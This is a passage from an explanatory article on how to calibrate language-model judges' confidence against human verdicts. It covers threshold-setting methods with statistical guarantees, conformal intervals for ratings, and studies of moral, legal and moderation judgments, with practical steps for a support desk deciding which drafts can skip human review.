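| 95% | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 90% | 260 | 19 | 7.3% | 9.8% | Pass |
| 85% | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% | Fail |

The desk keeps the 90% threshold and sends 52% of the drafts without review. At 85%, the observed disagreement rate is still under 10%, but the evidence isn't strong enough to accept that threshold. Because the bound is stricter for small samples, a threshold with fewer than 22 accepted drafts would fail even if the reviewer had agreed with every prediction.

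This example uses 10% for two different quantities, the share of disagreements that the desk tolerates and the risk that the true share is higher because its set of labelled drafts was unusually favourable. The desk could choose a smaller risk, such as 5%, but it would then accept fewer drafts.

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of TL;DR summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with the human majority. They used 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

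| Method | Share of pairs accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, accepting any confidence of 90% or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by observed disagreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade of three judges, threshold set by upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using the model's uncorrected confidence missed the target more than half the time. Choosing the threshold by the observed disagreement rate did too, because the true rate is about as likely to be above the observed rate as below it. Choosing it by an upper bound on the disagreement rate nearly doubled the success rate and reduced the share of pairs accepted by only two percentage points, although this method also used cheaper judges.

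### The cascade and its cost

In the cascade, Mistral-7B judges every pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and pairs that GPT-3.5-turbo also leaves undecided go to GPT-4-turbo. Jung and colleagues set each judge's threshold on the labelled pairs that the earlier judges had left undecided. They keep the risk for the whole cascade at 10% or less by allowing each judge a third of that risk. The two cheaper judges decided more than half of the accepted pairs. At a support desk, the reviewer would come last.

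Whether a cascade saves money depends on how it measures confidence. On Chatbot Arena with a target of 85%, a cascade with one simulated annotator cost 66% as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair, and it accepted 60.9% of the pairs. With five simulated annotators it accepted 63.2% but cost 2.8 times as much as the single GPT-4 run, so one annotator would be the better choice for most teams.

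The cascade also tended to leave out cases on which people disagree. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new verdicts on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of the verdicts matched the majority on pairs the cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% on pairs it left out. Differences in length and wording between the two answers did not explain which pairs it left out.

### What the guarantee covers

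The guarantee applies to the average across all accepted cases. Suppose 20 of the 260 drafts accepted at the 90% threshold concern refunds, and 10 of the 19 disagreements are about those. The reviewer then disagrees with half of the refund predictions and about 4% of the rest, but the threshold still meets the guarantee. If mistakes about refunds are expensive, the desk needs a separate threshold for refund drafts and enough labelled examples to set it.

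Individual reviewers will also agree with the model less often than a guarantee of agreement with the majority suggests. Suppose the model matches the majority on 90% of accepted cases, and the majority's choice gets about 90% of the votes, as it did on Chatbot Arena. A single reviewer would then agree with the model only about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A desk with one reviewer per draft should therefore calibrate on single verdicts.

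New cases must also resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to another group's. More than 90% of runs still met each target, from 70% to 90% agreement. At the 85% target, the accepted share was 55.4%, down from 63.2% in the ordinary test. These results are encouraging for a desk that changes the model writing its drafts, but a new product or a new reviewer could change the verdicts much more.

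Jin and colleagues had less success with the same procedure. With a target of 85% agreement and a cascade of open models, these are the shares of 1,000 runs that met the target:

| Confidence measure | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 86.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 74.9% |
| Simulated Annotators | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| Learned ranking | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |

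The guaranteed level is about 90%. Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to cases where higher confidence doesn't mean more agreement, and their learned ranking raised the success rate on every dataset.

But bad ordering alone should not break the guarantee. To end at an unsafe threshold, the procedure must first approve the highest threshold at which the true disagreement rate is too high. The chance of that is at most 10%, however badly the confidence orders the cases. Bad ordering should instead make the procedure stop early and accept few cases. Random variation in the test cases could explain some missed targets, but not a success rate of zero on HH-RLHF with 58.6% of cases accepted. A difference between the labelled and test cases is also an unlikely cause, because both came from random splits of the same data. The implementation may have kept searching below a threshold that had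 failed. A desk should test its own system on fresh verdicts before relying on the guarantee.

### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a less strict way to set the threshold and a confidence measure for comparisons that takes less compute. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the method shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a judge prefers the friendly reply with a probability of 95% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 62.5%, which reflects doubt that a single run would have hidden.

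The method then converts the average to entropy. With only two options, the conversion doesn't change the order of the cases, so any improvement in ranking comes from averaging. For every judge and dataset in the main tests, averaging probabilities gave better calibration and a higher AUROC than counting whether the two verdicts matched. Stated confidence again did badly. For Qwen2.5-7B, it had a lower ECE than the token probability on all three datasets, but its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than chance for choosing which cases to check.

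SCOPE scores the cases accepted at each confidence threshold. With a 10% limit on disagreement, each correct prediction adds 0.1, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. SCOPE chooses the lowest threshold that meets this condition. In the support desk example, the 85% threshold scores 275 × 0.1 − 25 × 0.9 = 5, so it passes, although it failed under the upper bound. It would still pass with 29 disagreements, an observed rate of 9.7%.

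The rule accepts more cases because its guarantee is weaker. Badshah and colleagues prove that the error rate stays within the limit on average across all the sets of labelled cases a team might have drawn. The upper bound gives a team at least a 90% probability that the error rate stays within the limit for the one set it has. In their tests, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% with a limit of 10%, so many individual runs must have exceeded the limit. A guarantee on the average may be enough for someone who runs hundreds of separate evaluations, but the upper bound is better for a support desk, which sets its threshold once and keeps using it.

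### Intervals for ratings

When reviewers score drafts from 1 to 5 instead of approving or rejecting them, a model can give an interval that should contain the human score 90% of the time. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds such intervals with conformal prediction, which uses errors on labelled cases to set their width.

In the simplest version, the desk takes 99 drafts with human ratings, calculates how far the model's score was from each rating, and sorts the errors. The 90th smallest error becomes the margin. If it is 0.8, a new draft with a score of 3.7 gets the interval from 2.9 to 4.5. The 99 old errors and the new one are equally likely to come in any order, so the new error is among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%. Like the threshold guarantee, this assumes the new draft is similar to the labelled ones.

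This version gives every draft an interval of the same width. Sheng and colleagues compared nine methods that use the judge's token probabilities for the scores 1 to 5, so that the intervals can be wider when the judge is less certain. The table shows results for one of the better methods, R2CCP, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The data are 1,600 summaries, half used for calibration, and the target is the average rating from three people.

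| Quality rated | Average width | Coverage | Squared error of the judge's score | Squared error of the interval's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 3.91 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 1.73 | 0.79 |

Coverage here means the share of human ratings that fall inside the interval, not the share of cases accepted. It was close to 90% for all four qualities, but the intervals were not equally useful. A coherence interval, with a width of 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, rules out only about a third of the scale.

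The midpoints were much closer to the human ratings than the judge's own scores were. Most of the improvement seems to come from correcting judges that are too harsh or too lenient. The midpoints ranked the summaries about as well as the mean of the judge's score distribution did (rank correlations of 0.512 and 0.514 for coherence). As with recalibration, the labels made the scores more accurate but added little information about individual cases.

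The method did worse on four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 cases each. R2CCP's intervals contained the human rating 84% to 86% of the time. Moving their ends to the nearest possible ratings, for example from 2.2–3.9 to 2–4, raised this to between 87% and 90%. A more cautious method reached 95% or more, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide and excluded almost nothing. Sheng and colleagues blame the small number of labelled cases. In theory, having few cases should make coverage vary more but not lower its average, so the more elaborate methods apparently fall short of their guaranteed coverage when labels are scarce.

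The intervals also reproduce the raters' habits. Sheng and colleagues give the example of teachers who mark down certain styles of writing. An interval calibrated on their marks will predict low scores for essays in those styles, which accurately forecasts the teachers' marks but is unfair to the students. An interval for the average of three ratings will be too narrow for one person's rating. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) applies conformal prediction to ratings from several judge models.

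### A practical procedure

For a desk that wants to send some drafts without review, the evidence supports the following steps.

1. Collect about 500 recent drafts with the kind of verdict that matters, which for most desks is one reviewer's decision. Draw them at random. Lail's method of labelling the cases where a model knows least is good for learning, but cases chosen that way don't resemble future ones, so they can't be used to set a threshold.

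2. Ask the model to forecast the reviewer's verdict and read the token probability, because it ranked human preferences better than stated confidence in most comparisons. For pairs of drafts, average over both orders. Then keep the prompt fixed, since Kim and Kang found that a different prompt can change the token probabilities of the same answers considerably.

3. Check the order of the cases before correcting any numbers. If the AUROC is near 0.5, rescaling will not help. Examples of past verdicts are the cheapest remedy to try, and a linear probe or a learned ranking is worth considering only with thousands of labels.

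4. Set the threshold with the upper bound, using labelled drafts that played no part in the earlier steps. In the TL;DR test, this met the target in 90.8% of runs, compared with 47.5% for a threshold based on observed disagreement. If too few drafts pass, the desk can collect more labels, which tightens the bound, or tolerate more disagreement.

5. Recalibrate only if someone will read the confidence as a probability or use it to calculate costs. Temperature scaling on labels from the same task is the safest choice, and it did little harm with as few as 16 labels. If the threshold applies to the corrected numbers, convert it in the same way.

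6. Keep sending the reviewer a random sample of the drafts that pass the threshold, and count disagreements separately for important groups such as refunds. Without this sample, the desk would get no more verdicts on the drafts it sends automatically and couldn't notice that the reviewer's standards or the customers' questions had changed.

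## Moral, legal and moderation cases, and judgments reached slowly

Most of the verdicts in the studies so far came from annotators, crowdworkers or website visitors who may have spent only seconds on each case. A support desk that handles disputed refund claims may care more about the verdict its reviewer would reach after checking the facts. Lail defines that target as the score each annotator "would settle on given unlimited care", and treats every actual rating as that score plus random noise.

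Averaging many quick ratings gives the considered score if the noise averages out to zero, as Lail assumes, but haste can also push verdicts in one direction. Suppose the reviewer approves 80% of drafts at a glance but only 65% after checking them, because some fluent drafts contain errors. A model that is perfectly calibrated on her quick verdicts would overstate her considered approval rate by 15 percentage points, and collecting more quick verdicts wouldn't expose the error.

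The evidence on considered verdicts is thin, and few of the studies measure calibration.

### The same questions at different speeds

For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected quick and slow answers from the same people. Ought, which ran the project with Oxford researchers, describes the aim on its web page *Predicting Slow Judgments* as well-calibrated predictions of human judgments, made by systems that could ask a person for guidance in unfamiliar situations.

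Volunteers stated the probability that a claim was true. Some claims were estimation problems, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Volunteers could not look anything up for these, and they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. The other claims were politicians' statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For these, volunteers could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

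People often started at 50% and moved toward 0% or 100% as they had more time. Confident first answers were less likely to change. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

The models had to predict the probability that a particular person would give at the end. The table shows mean squared error.

| Prediction | Estimation problems | Political statements |
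|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average answer to true claims or to false ones | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Best model, trained with all the slow answers | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, trained with 3% of the slow answers | 0.112 | 0.127 |

These models were simple statistical methods that predate chatbots, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The second row is still useful because it shows that predicting everyone would reach the known correct answer scored worse than always predicting 50%, since people were often unsure or wrong.

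On the estimation problems in the last row, the best model kept about two thirds of its advantage over a constant 50% after losing 97% of the slow answers. This seems encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few slow answers, but the test was easy because the quick and slow answers were so similar.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to testing models. Extra time had only a small effect, and they couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of the volunteers were equally skilled, so the models had little to learn about individuals. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models of the time to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. Current language models know far more about such questions, which probably removes much of that last problem, but better models can't make up for uninformative human data. Evans and colleagues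 recommended tasks where answers improve steadily with extra work, more answers per person, and judgments that are partly subjective. They tried one such task, in which researchers rated how useful papers were for their own work, but too few people took part.

They reported squared error but no measure of calibration. No later study seems to have recorded people's quick and considered verdicts on the same cases and checked a language model's confidence against both. Ought has discontinued the app that collected the data.

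### Moral dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters read a detailed story and give reasons, which takes more thought than clicking on a label, though nobody recorded how long they spent. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 verdicts each. To limit memorisation, the researchers chose posts from after the GPT models' training cutoff, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and kept only the 7% that that model never recognised as coming from the forum.

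The researchers asked each model whether the behaviour was acceptable, repeating the question once for every human verdict, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people. The GPT models were off by about 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of ten models from several companies did slightly better, at 22 points. The match was close when people nearly all agreed, but on evenly split dilemmas the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

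The growing gap is weaker evidence about moral understanding than it seems. The table shows the gap in percentage points for two simple forecasts, assuming that dilemmas are spread evenly within each band. The researchers' bands are almost equal in size.

| People who share the majority's verdict | Always forecasting 50% | Always giving the majority's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 5 | 45 |
| 60–70% | 15 | 35 |
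| 70–80% | 25 | 25 |
| 80–90% | 35 | 15 |
| 90–100% | 45 | 5 |
| Average | 25 | 25 |

A model that always picked the majority's side of each dilemma would show an even steeper decline than the real models did. On average, the GPT models did no better than a constant forecast of 50%. The study measured the distance between shares, not calibration, and its main prompt asked for the model's own verdict instead of a forecast. In the survey experiments described earlier, models usually came closer to people when they wrote percentages, and they might here too.

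Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the model a different set of moral values in each run, such as honesty or compassion. They drew the values according to how often people mention them when explaining their verdicts on similar topics. The gap fell from 22 points to 8 on average, which is far better than either forecast in the table, and from 31 points to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. Even 32 random draws from the exact human shares would miss by about 7 points on average, so a gap of 5 is surprisingly low. The value frequencies came from explanations in the same dataset, so the method needs a test on new dilemmas.

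### Courts and juries

*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement of calibration on legal decisions. It studies the European Court of Human Rights, where a chamber of seven judges decides most contested cases by majority vote. The researchers trained LegalBERT, a small classifier built for legal text, on decisions up to 2016 and used it to predict whether the court had found a violation in decisions from 2017 to 2019. They compared its probabilities with the court's decisions, using expected calibration error (ECE), and with the judges' votes, using total variation distance. Only 112 of the 1,575 test decisions had a split vote.

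| Decisions | ECE, original | ECE, temperature-scaled | Distance from votes, original | Distance from votes, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.233 | 0.030 | 0.251 | 0.372 |
| Split | 0.299 | 0.080 | 0.410 | 0.283 |

On unanimous decisions, temperature scaling almost eliminated the calibration error but moved the probabilities further from the votes. Arithmetic can explain the greater distance. If a classifier is right 75% of the time and always assigns its answer a probability of 100%, its average distance from the unanimous vote is 0.25. If it assigns 75% instead, the average distance rises to 0.375 (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75). The measured distances are almost the same as these.

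Distance from the votes therefore rewards overconfidence when the judges all agree but the model can't predict which way. The calibrated 75% is more useful to a lawyer who wants to know the chance of winning. Distance from the votes matters more to someone who wants to know how divided the bench will be, and LegalBERT gave little indication of that. Among split decisions, the correlation between how hard a case was for the model and how much the judges disagreed was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

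Xu and colleagues left out large language models, partly because the decisions might have been in the models' training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that accuracy in general forecasting was up to 0.26 higher on questions resolved before a model's training cutoff. Gemini models also gave more extreme probabilities on those questions, while Anthropic's models did not.

This can ruin a calibration test. Suppose a model remembers half of a court's old rulings and predicts 60% of the others correctly. It's right 80% of the time on the old rulings, so a team that calibrates it on them will get a confidence of 80% on new cases, where it is right only 60% of the time. Splitting cases by date prevents this only if the test cases are also newer than everything in the model's training text. (LegalBERT dates from 2020, so the 2017–2019 test set doesn't meet this condition.)

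*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) measures calibration on a legal task in which a language model must pick the correct holding (the legal rule that a past decision established) or abstain. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 correctly labelled items cut its ECE from 0.504 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.658 to 0.889. Training it to copy another model's probabilities, without any correct labels, gave nearly the same ECE (0.025) but an AUROC of only 0.777.

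The strongest models picked the right holding at rates well above chance when given only the citation, so they had clearly learned some of the case law. Hiding case names and citations lowered their scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, which suggests that they didn't depend on that knowledge. But picking out an existing holding is more like answering a law exam question than forecasting how a court will rule.

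Other legal studies are less informative about calibration. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) correlates models' answers with people's judgments of whether something is "covered", a question about the ordinary meaning of words. GPT-4 reversed its answer on some items when the question's wording changed, and 14 of the 15 models might have seen the human data in training. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulates juries with language models and finds patterns known from legal psychology, such as first impressions that are hard to change. It compares behaviour and doesn't show whether the simulated juries would predict real verdicts.

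In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy and Carlson (2026) predicted individual mock jurors' verdicts in a wrongful-termination case from questionnaires the jurors filled in beforehand. Ordinary classifiers outperformed professional jury consultants who had the same information. The study didn't use language models, and its main result is this comparison, not a measure of calibration.

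Even calibrated forecasts for individual jurors wouldn't give a calibrated forecast for the jury. In most American states a criminal verdict has to be unanimous. If each of twelve jurors had an independent 90% chance of voting to convict, all twelve would do so only 28% of the time. But jurors discuss the case and change their minds, so a forecast of the verdict also has to account for the discussion.

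### Content moderation

Moderation produces far more labelled decisions than courts do. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small linear model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong. The language model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", the last meaning that the policy doesn't settle the case. The linear model combines the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" flags into a probability that the verdict matches the reference label. As Lail notes, the flags are only the language model's own account of why it is unsure.

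The researchers used 1,680 English texts, labelled for categories such as hate and violence, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table compares the AUROC of the best single token-probability measure with that of the combination.

| Moderating model | Texts, single measure | Texts, combination | Videos, single measure | Videos, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
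| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

The combination was better for every model on texts, but results on videos were mixed. Each video test included only 45 wrong verdicts, so small differences there could be due to chance.

Bachar and colleagues say that step-by-step reasoning inflated confidence and harmed calibration, and they left it out of their main results. They list AUROC, F1 (a measure of classification accuracy) and cost as their measures, but not calibration error. They also removed many correct verdicts from the data to balance the two classes. This makes errors look more common than they are, so the second model's probabilities would need recalibration before use on ordinary content.

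The researchers assumed that a human review costs about 64% as much as a missed error. With calibrated probabilities, the rule for asking a person would follow directly from the costs:

ask a person if P(error) × cost of a missed error > cost of a review

At these prices, review is worthwhile only when the verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The researchers instead searched for the threshold with the lowest cost on validation data. This method works even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

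For GPT-4o mini on texts, they report a cost of $38 with the combination, $132 with the best single measure, and $127 with no review. The number of cases sent to people fell from 331 to 148. But their cost formula adds the cost of every error that goes uncaught and subtracts the cost of every error that reviewers catch, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. The test contained 150 errors, which implies a cost of about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review. The 148 reviews alone would then cost $80, more than twice the reported total.

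If we charge once for each missed error and once for each review, the combination costs roughly $120 in total, compared with more than $200 for the single measure (both estimated from the published figures). The combination is a much cheaper way to choose cases for review, but it saves hardly anything compared with trusting every verdict. It would benefit a platform far more if mistakes there cost many times as much as reviews.

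### Working with few considered verdicts

Ought estimated that one slow judgment could take five hours. At that rate, the 500 labelled cases suggested earlier for setting a threshold would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work. A desk could use quick verdicts to learn which drafts are riskier, and save slow ones for checking whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. In the earlier example, where approval falls from 80% to 65%, an estimate of the lower figure from 50 slow verdicts would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is enough to notice the drop but not to measure it precisely.

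Platt scaling can correct this kind of drop, but temperature scaling can't. But if the reviewer changes her mind only about drafts with factual errors, and the model can't tell which drafts those are, any correction will just spread the doubt over all the drafts. To identify the ones with errors, the model would need the information she looks up, such as the order history.

Considered verdicts also tend to exist only for cases that somebody chose to examine. Settled disputes leave no ruling, and a busy reviewer looks closely at the drafts that the model rated unlikely to be approved or that a customer complained about. She might approve 60% of those but 95% of the rest, so a model calibrated on her careful reviews would predict much too low an approval rate for ordinary drafts. The random sampling recommended earlier avoids this.

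Having her judge a few of them again some weeks later would also help. Lail points out that one rating per person per case isn't enough to distinguish disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency. If she reverses a third of her own verdicts, even a forecaster with a perfect model of her habits will often be wrong about her next verdict.
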